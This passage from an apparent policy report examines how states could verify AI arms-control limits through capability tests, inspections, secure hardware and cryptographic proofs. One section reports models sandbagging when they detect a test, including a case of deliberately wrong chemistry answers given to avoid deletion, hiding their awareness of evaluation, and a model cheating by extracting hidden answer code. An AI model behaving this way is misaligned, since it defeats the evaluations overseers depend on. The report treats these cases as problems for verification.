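| A fault in the test | Innocent | Reading the logs and rebuilding the simulated network |
| Different elicitation | Usually innocent, but guilty if State A deliberately used poor tools | Repeating the test with State A's own prompts and tools |
| Improvement after the declaration | Innocent only if State A reported it | Dates of new tools and fine-tuning |
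| A different model version | Either | Comparing the hashes of the two files |
| Concealment by the state | Guilty | Sealed test logs, staff and intelligence |
| Underperformance by the model itself | Innocent on State A's part | Fine-tuning and the model's raw chain of thought |

The last possible cause is that the model detected that State A was testing it and deliberately performed below its ability. State A would then have declared a figure that was much too low but believed it was correct.

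### Ruling out chance

Chance is the cheapest cause to check. If the model's true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, the probability of three or more successes in ten is 1 minus the probabilities of none, one and two:

P = 1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 − 45 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^8 ≈ 7%.

A model that exactly matched its declaration would score three in ten or better in about one quick check out of fourteen, so this result doesn't refute the declared rate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that the result leaves plausible, runs from about 7% to 65%.

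State B could also manufacture a bad result by asking for one quick check after another. If the assessors ran ten checks on the same 10% model, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one produced three or more successes. The agreement should fix the number of attempts before each test, and the commission should look at all the results together.

If the assessors make 40 new attempts and 12 succeed, the observed rate is again 30%, but a model with a true rate of 10% would succeed at least 12 times in only about one in 2,600 such tests. The confidence interval narrows to between 17% and 47%. The model's true success rate with these tools and on this network therefore almost certainly exceeds 10%, but the result doesn't help distinguish between the other six causes. The 40 attempts must all be new because, if State B had asked for them on the basis of the first three successes, counting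 those three again would bias the total upwards. Ideally, the assessors would spread the attempts over several versions of the network, in case one happens to suit the model.

Small tests also miss real violations. Suppose the assessors make 40 attempts and flag any model that succeeds at least eight times, which a model at the limit would do about 4% of the time. They would catch a model with a true success rate of 20% only 56% of the time. With 200 attempts and a threshold of 28 successes, they would catch it about 99% of the time, and the false alarm rate would stay about the same.

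The result for Northgate's weakened model, 26 successes in 200 attempts, falls in between. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would score at least that high about one time in ten. This result was enough to justify keeping the model from the army, because State A was asking for permission and had to show that the model was under the limit. If the army already had the model, the same result would be a poor basis for accusing State A of a breach.

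### How far a flag should change an opinion

State B should take a flag less seriously if the test often flags compliant states. Suppose there is a 5% chance before the test that State A is in breach, and that the test flags 90% of breaches but also, through bad luck or faulty equipment, 10% of compliant cases. Out of 1,000 such cases, the test would flag 45 of the 50 breaches and 95 of the 950 compliant cases. Only 45 of the 140 flags would be correct, so one flag raises the chance of a breach from 5% to about 32%.

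A second flag from a test with the same error rates multiplies the odds of a breach by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), from 45:95 to 405:95. The chance of a breach is then about 81%, so State A would still be innocent in almost one case in five. A third flag would raise the chance of a breach to about 97%. If the second test finds nothing, the chance falls back to 5%.

This arithmetic works only if the tests are independent. Suppose half of all false flags come from a flaw that the second test repeats, such as a badly built network. A compliant state flagged by the first test would then have a 55% chance of being flagged again, and the chance of a breach after two flags would be about 44%.

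The result also depends on the initial level of suspicion. A government that began with a 30% suspicion would reach 79% after a single flag, while a neutral observer who began at 5% would reach 32%. Both would have reasoned correctly, so the commission needs a standard of evidence that doesn't depend on how much State B already distrusted State A.

A recent test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a flaw of this kind. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and an older one never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), which is too consistent to be chance.

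But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had no login credentials and did difficult work. The 23 successes are therefore strong evidence about attacks from inside a network and much weaker evidence about attacks from outside. Another hundred runs on the same network would have repeated the error. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test attacks from inside and outside separately.

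### One model, two scores

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that presents a task to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

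The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under this harness, well above its best result under the Standard harness.

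The better score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. If States A and B regulated elicitation only by capping each attempt at 100 million tokens, these results suggest that they would leave out one of the largest influences on the score, the harness. The agreement would have to specify the harness too, or let the assessors use the best one they could find.

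ARC Prize publishes both figures because the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with its maker's own tools. The Provider Adapter figure is closer to what State B needs to know, since State A's army would use the best tools it had.

Developers and governments can each choose the figure that suits them. A company with a product to sell wants the higher score, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that changing two settings tripled the score of an earlier OpenAI model, whose low result had puzzled the company. A state under an arms limit would want the lower score, and could declare 62.7% without lying.

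Outsiders can also create a false gap by comparing scores from different test methods. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement but smaller than the published comparison suggested.

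### One model, three time horizons

Assessors can also disagree about what counts as a success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

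| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same attempts by the same model. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but some of that evidence was test scores that OpenAI, the company under assessment, had supplied.

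A simulated network attack would raise the same difficulty. The model might get the password it needs by breaking into the computer that runs the simulation. State B would call this an impressive attack, while State A would say the test was broken. The states could agree to leave such attempts out of the score and report them separately. But when METR excluded the cheating attempts for its middle figure, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the interval became almost uselessly wide. A better remedy is to repair the network and rerun the excluded attempts.

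### Why a success outweighs a failure

Tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. When other researchers gave the same model better software tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first try and all of them when allowed several tries. Anyone who relied on the first result would have underestimated the model's success rate by up to a factor of 20.

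One success does not show that a model exceeds a limit such as 10%, because a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is well below it. The asymmetry applies instead to the success rate. If one competent team gets 13% under the agreed conditions and another gets 6%, the lower result does not cancel the higher one. The commission would have to ask whether the second team had worse tools or less skill, or whether chance explains the difference. Somebody also has to read the logs for cheating and set-up errors before counting the successes as genuine.

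A low score becomes less reliable with time because the user may add computing power or better tools. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind or the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out in *Position* that a user can also add assets that outsiders don't have, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws.

An army's hackers may well have a collection of such flaws that outside assessors would lack. The assessors cannot reproduce this advantage in a test, so State B can learn from a low result only what the model could do without it. Goemans and colleagues suggest judging a model by what a user with given resources could get it to do in a given time. State B could adopt that standard, but it would have to guess at State A's most secret resources.

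### Models that recognise a test

Many current models can often tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may sandbag, or deliberately do worse, perhaps because its training has led it to treat a high score as a reason for developers to restrict or retrain it. A low score would then measure the model's behaviour in tests and be weak evidence of its ability.

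O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI and the assessor Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry exam. A note among the materials stated that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. The case shows that a model can sandbag, but because the researchers had planted the note, it doesn't show how often models do so in ordinary tests.

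Models often seem to recognise when they are being tested. In AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Assessors who look for a remark such as "this appears to be a test" would therefore miss most cases. These figures don't show that the model held back, since a model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can.

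METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about its test environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating was so easy to see, and might worry more if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

With the error rates above, a test that finds nothing lowers State B's estimate of the chance of a breach from 5% to about 0.6%. If half the models the test would otherwise catch held back, it would flag only 45% of breaches, and a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 3%. A flag would keep most of its value as evidence, because holding back can only lower a score.

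Fine-tuning only partly remedies sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart expect it to work for known kinds of attack, where people can supply examples to train on. It would not work reliably for an attack that no human has thought of.

### What governments found in Chinese models

Governments already compare a rival country's claims about its AI with their own measurements. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so American and British officials can test them without permission.

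In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Most of this gap came from the choice of tests, and it doesn't show that DeepSeek published false scores. Before running its own tests, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one public science exam to make sure that it had set the model up properly. On that exam, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a programming test that CAISI had built and never published, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%.

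Models may do better on public tests because the questions were in their training data. A developer may also publish only its best results. In arms-control terms, DeepSeek's declaration may have been correct but incomplete. CAISI guarded against selective reporting in its own assessment by choosing its tests before it saw the results. But DeepSeek can't rerun a secret programming test, so it has to take that part of the finding on trust. States A and B could avoid this problem by having a jointly appointed team hold the secret tests.

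In July, CAISI published a similar comparison for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished programming test. Z.ai had reported no results for cyber capability, so CAISI had no claim to check in the area that matters most for an agreement like the one between States A and B.

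The GLM test also produced two examples of innocent differences. CAISI's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower until it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also tested a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. The compressed and full files would have different hashes, but CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores with the compressed version.

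British tests of GLM-5.2 gave broadly similar results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and a model from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. It thinks it probably underestimated the two models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. The agreement between CAISI and AISI is reassuring, but they are allies that work together, so State B should count their results as less than two independent flags.

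UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's results on the 32-step network attack that AISI also used for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best American models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which used other tests, was more favourable and suggested that the leading models' advantage might be shrinking on some long tasks.

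Under the agreement between States A and B, a score of one in ten would be exactly at the limit and would not show whether the model's true success rate was above or below it. A model with a true rate of 5% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 30% would succeed no more than once about 15% of the time. The result was still useful to the two governments because they only wanted to know whether Kimi K3 was close to the best American models, but checking compliance with a legal limit takes many more attempts.

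### What released models leave out

None of these tests measured a model that China's government or armed forces had chosen to keep secret. A released model shows only the minimum its developer can build, because the developer decides what to release and when, and may keep a better model for its own use, as American companies do.

Estimates of how far China is behind have the same weakness, because they usually compare release dates. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a Tom's Hardware article from late November 2026, suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, compared with an estimate of three to six months in September. It also reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If a company finished a model but held it back for three months, its measured lag would grow by three months while its actual ability stayed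 the same.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet many Americans still fear a secret Chinese advantage. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian considers the problem more psychological than technical. She is probably right about the public debate, but an arms-control inspector would have a sound reason to share part of the worry, because no amount of testing released models can rule out a better one on a military server.

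### When to ask, retest or find a breach

States A and B need to decide in advance how much evidence justifies each response. Asking a question is a mild response, so it can require little evidence. State B could be entitled to an explanation whenever the declared success rate would produce a result at least as high as the observed one less than 10% of the time. If the declared rate were 10%, three successes in ten attempts would qualify, because a result that high would occur only 7% of the time. State B could also be entitled to an explanation if it found a file whose hash doesn't match the registry or a tool that State A hadn't declared. State A would have fourteen days to reply and could open its sealed test logs to support its account.

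A retest takes more time and exposes more of State A's secrets. It should follow if State A doesn't explain the gap, or if a model at the 10% limit would have less than a 5% chance of scoring that high. Twelve successes in 40 attempts would easily meet the second condition. A new team would build its own version of the network to avoid repeating the first team's mistakes. It would first try to reproduce the declared figure with State A's own prompts and tools, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's science score. If it couldn't, it would have to look for a set-up error or a different version of the model before going further. It would then make 200 new attempts under the agreed conditions.

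The commission could find a breach of the deployment limit if at least 32 of those 200 attempts succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 10% would reach 32 successes less than 1% of the time. The logs would also have to show that the successes were genuine, and the file and tools would have to be ones the army was using.

This standard would protect a compliant state but would often miss small violations. It would catch a model with a true success rate of 20% about 94% of the time, but it would catch a model with a rate of 13% only about one time in eight. With 1,000 attempts and a threshold of 124 successes, the chance of catching the 13% model would rise to about 73%. At ten hours per attempt, with 50 attempts running at once, that test would take a little over eight days.

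The commission needs separate evidence to find that State A knowingly made a false declaration, because State A may not have known that the model exceeded the limit. The sealed logs are the best place to look. If State A recorded a rate of 30% and declared 10%, it concealed the result. If it recorded 10%, the commission has to look for another explanation for the gap.

In the example, State A opens its log, which shows four successes in 40 attempts. State A admits that the army has since connected the model to a better harness and that nobody updated the registry. The new team tests the model with both harnesses. It succeeds in 19 of 200 attempts with the old harness and 44 of 200 with the new one. The commission finds that State A reported its original figure honestly but failed to declare the new harness, and that its army is breaching the 10% limit.

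## How to inspect without exposing secrets

To reach that finding, the new team had to run State A's model with the tools its army really uses and open its test log. State B needed to know only whether the model was within the limit, but it could also have learned from the inspection how State A's army attacks networks and how well.

### When no level of access is safe

A state can always show that it is complying with an arms agreement by letting its rival inspect, but the inspection may also show the rival where to strike. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main reason states so seldom limit their arms. An agreement that relies on inspection must therefore allow enough access for the chance of detection to deter a breach, without giving the inspecting state so much military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than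 keep the agreement.

Let p be the chance that State B detects a breach by State A. Deterrence sets a minimum, p_min, and State A's safety sets a maximum, p_max. An agreement is possible only if

p_min ≤ p_max.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the maximum depends on what each state could gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose two states are dividing a peace worth 100 units, and State A could get 40 by expelling the inspectors and arming. With only satellites and spies, State B has a 20% chance of detecting a breach and could get 35 by turning on State A. Neither state will accept less than it could get by breaking the agreement, so an agreement is possible only if these two figures add up to no more than 100.

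If each extra percentage point of detection raises State B's figure by 0.5, the total reaches 100 when p is 70%. If deterrence needs 60%, both states can accept anything from 60% to 70%. But if each extra point raises State B's figure by 1, the total reaches 100 when p is 45%, which is below the 60% that deterrence needs, so no level of access is acceptable to both. These numbers are invented, and no government could measure the real ones.

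In the model, some agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned nothing beyond compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspecting without exposing secrets is harder when the item being limited is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. It is harder still when those places contain other secrets. Britain opposed inspections of its forces in the early 1930s partly to hide that its stocks of war material had become dangerously low. It did accept limits on battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard.

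Coe and Vaynman support the theory with evidence from the Cold War, Iraq and the years between the world wars. The arms races in those cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and other disputes also divided the states involved, so the figure doesn't show that fear of inspection caused that much arming.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

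After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

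Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

The Iraq case shows how spying undermines inspections as a source of evidence. Once a state has reason to think that inspectors work for its enemy, it will refuse access whether or not it is cheating, so a refusal is little evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the 2003 Iraq War would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened the regime. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the United States wanted to remove Saddam and Iraq had lied about its weapons for years.

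A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state complied would, in principle, remove the conflict between openness and safety. But neutrality is hard to guarantee. The UN teams in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, and their neutrality was compromised.

### Where data centres and models fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain which technologies states manage to limit. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see. The paper applies these variables to 24 military technologies.

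| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few difficulties | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, space technology: almost no agreements |

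Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. In their conclusion, they say they expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, but AI was not among the 24 technologies they tested.

AI models fit the description well. The same model can help a technician repair a network or a soldier attack one, and switching between the two uses takes no time. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so it can spread quickly through an army and an economy.

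Data centres are a less clear case because, although large ones are easy to find, a single building may support online shopping, scientific research and intelligence work. War on the Rocks warns that an inspector who checked its chips and network traffic could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its training.

The declaration rule between States A and B avoids part of this problem because it covers every run above the threshold, whatever its purpose. Inspectors have to measure the amount of computing but not decide whether it is military. Coe and Vaynman mention that, similarly, the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, between the world wars to make armies easier to check. That would have crippled their economies, whereas declaring a training run is only a small burden on a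 company. The deployment limit cannot avoid the problem in this way because it applies only to models that the armed forces hold.

States could also keep military and commercial AI in separate buildings. Inspectors could then visit the commercial buildings without going near military secrets, although they would still need some way to check the military buildings.

### How earlier inspectors learned less

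In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Both sides knew that every visit was also a chance to spy. They also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

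Better seismographs outside the country could have done more to find a secret test than the four extra visits the two governments were arguing about. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 suspicious tremors a year and one is a secret test. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would find it 6% of the time, and seven visits 14%. If better seismographs cut the list to ten tremors, three visits would find it 30% of the time.

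The INF Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. According to Coe and Vaynman, it later decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The final treaty gave inspectors less access and let them use instruments to answer narrower questions.

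One such question concerned two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls them "externally identical", while The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes the SS-25 as slightly larger. According to the official history of the American inspection agency, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the worry was that an SS-25's closed launch canister might contain an SS-20. American negotiators argued that the number of warheads distinguished the missiles, with one on the SS-25 and three on the SS-20.

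The Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming out of the canister. Three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons from one, and the inspectors compared their readings with reference measurements from the summer of 1989. They did not have to open the canister or see a warhead. According to Dupree's *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, this was the treaty's only check that involved the nuclear parts of a weapon.

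The host also had to trust the detector, which might have secretly recorded more than neutrons. Under START I, the inspecting side had to give the host one of each item of equipment, except the calibration source, to examine or buy before the first use, as the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out. New START used neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018).

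The Chemical Weapons Convention relies more on rules than on instruments. Under managed access, a host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty, and can ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

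Data centres could use much the same managed-access rules as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would choose halls at random, count racks and read power meters while screens were off and customers' names were covered. The convention offers only modest reassurance, because no member requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a state with something to hide.

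Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement, a physical reading that experts on both sides can check independently. The proposed substitutes are mostly computer programs that examine secret data and release only an answer.

### Testing in a building that both sides guard

In the test of Northgate's weakened model, State A has to protect the weights and the assessors have to protect the simulated network. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

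The two states would first search the building and cut its connections to the outside. They would buy more machines than they needed, then draw lots to decide which to use and which to take apart. Experts from both sides would read the program that runs the test and record its hash. State A would bring in the encrypted model and the assessors would bring in the encrypted network. After checking that the model's hash matched the one in the registry, the program would make 200 attempts and print the number of successes on a sheet of paper. Guards from both states would read the sheet before anyone left, then destroy every drive except the one with the logs. They would lock that one in a safe that needed a key from each state.

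An output this small can leak very little of the weights. A number from 0 to 200 contains less than 8 bits of information. A trillion-byte model file contains 8 trillion bits, so even a thousand such results could carry less than a billionth of it.

But the number may itself be secret. State B would learn from a score of zero that State A's army has a poor tool, just as France and Germany would have learned from inspectors that Britain's stores were empty. The program could instead print only whether the army may have the model. For a model already in service, it could print one of three answers based on the agreed standards for 200 attempts: no action below 28 successes, a retest from 28 to 31, and grounds for finding a breach at 32 or more.

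A one-word answer would also hide faults in the test. When a misconfigured router distorted the British institute's Zero Energy results, somebody had to examine the network to understand what the successes meant. The joint team should therefore be allowed to read the logs inside the building after every test, but not to take notes out. Its members would still remember some of what they read, so there is a reason to keep the team small.

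The neutral data centre is still a proposal. In the small-model trial by Anthropic, the UK institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, the organisations could inspect the code together before it ran on their private data.

### Chips that report only a result

Secure chips could remove the need for a shared building. With confidential computing, a chip keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it and uses a built-in key to sign a statement of which program it ran. State A could run the agreed test in its own data centre and send State B the result with the chip's signature. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing.

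Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. State B would have to trust that State A had not extracted the key and forged the signature, and State A would have to trust that the chip could not secretly leak the model. Both would have to trust the manufacturer, which is difficult if it is based in one of the two countries.

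A chip could also count its own operations, which would help verify the declaration rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews three designs. The cheapest would use counters already in Nvidia's H100 chip, but these were designed for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. The second would put a separate guard processor beside the chip, in a tamper-proof case. The third would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors, so the extra circuitry is not the main obstacle.

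Nobody has a working prototype of a secure meter. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have the meter. Ansari based the review on published work and did not try to break any of the designs.

The solution used for neutron detectors, giving the host a copy to examine, would be much harder to apply to a chip with billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a finished chip against its published design as an open problem. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA does, because no device can resist every attack by a state. Rivals could develop such hardware together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification research as one of the more suitable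 areas for cooperation, but warns that a partner might plant a hidden flaw in anything the two sides build together.

### Proving what happened in a training run

State A may want to prove, without revealing its data or methods, that a training run used the declared compute. It could save a copy of the model at regular intervals during the run and deposit hashes of each copy, the training data and the code. Afterwards, State B would pick some intervals at random. Machines in the neutral data centre would repeat the training from the start of each chosen interval and check whether they arrived at the next saved copy.

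As with the server racks, 59 checks would probably expose a run in which 5% of the intervals were false. Northgate's run of 2.4 × 10^26 operations is divided into 10,000 intervals, so those checks would take about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. A neutral data centre with 1,000 chips could finish them in 41 days and would report only whether the copies matched.

The recomputed results would never exactly match the declared ones, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The checking program has to allow small differences, and a cheat could try to hide changes within that allowance. Baker and colleagues also want tests for data and code designed to fool the check. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared run took place, not that State A carried out no others.

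A zero-knowledge proof would go further by letting State B check mathematically that a statement about sealed data is true without seeing the data. Nobody would have to repeat any training in a shared building. However, proving a claim about a whole large training run would take far more computing than the run itself, and Ansari lists proofs of training among the least mature of 20 proposed mechanisms.

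Proofs about simple numbers are already practical and could protect some of State A's restricted registry fields. State B can currently read the number of chips at each declared site, which would help it choose targets in a war. State A could instead seal each number x with a secret random number r, using

C = g^x × h^r,

where g and h are public numbers, all the arithmetic is modulo a very large prime, and nobody knows how to write h as a power of g. When State B multiplies the seals for all the sites, the exponents add up. State A then discloses only the total number of chips and the sum of its random numbers, and State B checks that they match the product.

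State B learns the national total, which it can compare with factory and customs records, but not the size of any one site. State A must also give a standard proof that no sealed number is negative; otherwise it could use a negative number to hide chips. Inspectors could pick a few sites at random, have State A open only the seals for those sites, and count the chips there. The method cannot show that State A included every site. It also hides little about the largest sites, which satellites can see.

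| Method | What the other state learns | Who has to trust the hardware | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in a jointly guarded building | An agreed result | Both states, after choosing and examining the machines together | Small trials of the software; no neutral data centre yet |
| Confidential computing | A result and which program produced it | Both states, and both depend on the manufacturer | On sale, but not secure enough for rival states |
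| Metering inside the chip | The number of operations | The inspecting state must trust the count; the host must trust that nothing else leaks | No working prototype |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the saved copies match | Both states must trust the machines that repeat the work | Needs research on deliberate deception |
| Proof about sealed numbers | A total | Neither, for the arithmetic; inspectors still have to count chips | Usable now |

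### What harmless data can reveal

A War on the Rocks article argues that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. Software that detects a forbidden training run might also be used to work out a company's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power from data that looked harmless when the state released it. States would also have to consider what future software might reveal from stored records. The article gives plausible examples but no measurements. The concern isn't entirely new, since Vaynman discussed the conflict between transparency and security at an earlier Belfer Center seminar, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

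State A's sample registry entry shows that outsiders could work out restricted information from public records even without AI. State A restricted the dates of the run to hide the size of its cluster, but the filing dates were public. It reported the end of the run nine days after the 21-day deadline, so anyone who saw the report appear on 2 August 2027 could count back 30 days and conclude that the run ended on 3 July. The first version of the entry was due 30 days before the run began, so if it appeared on 11 December 2026, the run probably started around 10 January. From those dates, the public compute figure and the known speed of the chips, an outsider could calculate that State A had used about 40,000 chips.

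Software may also be able to learn a lot from routine measurements such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. This could help inspectors find undeclared training, but also help spies learn when a rival was training. However, the computing centres were not trying to hide anything, and recognising that training is under way is much easier than discovering how a company does it.

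The claim is therefore convincing for detailed streams of data but not for every kind of report. A power meter that takes a reading every second produces about 31.5 million numbers a year, and better software may find new patterns in them. No software can extract more from a single yes-or-no answer than the answer contains, but repeated questions can reveal much more. State B could ask whether a model's success rate was above 50%, then above 25% or 75% depending on the answer. If it kept halving the range this way, ten answers would be enough to find the rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. The agreement should fix both the questions and how often State B may ask them.

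War on the Rocks calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what an instrument collected, kept and passed on. A sealed power meter could meet this standard by releasing one total a month and erasing the individual readings. Inspectors would then lose detail that might have exposed a short undeclared run, so the two states would have to decide how much detection to give up.

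The leak in the registry is easier to fix. The secretariat could publish all filings together at the end of each quarter, say only that a report was late, and round the compute figure. Outsiders then couldn't date the run's start or end to within about three months. The public would wait longer to learn that State A had missed a deadline, but State B would still see it in the restricted record the next morning.

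## How to make technology cooperation depend on compliance

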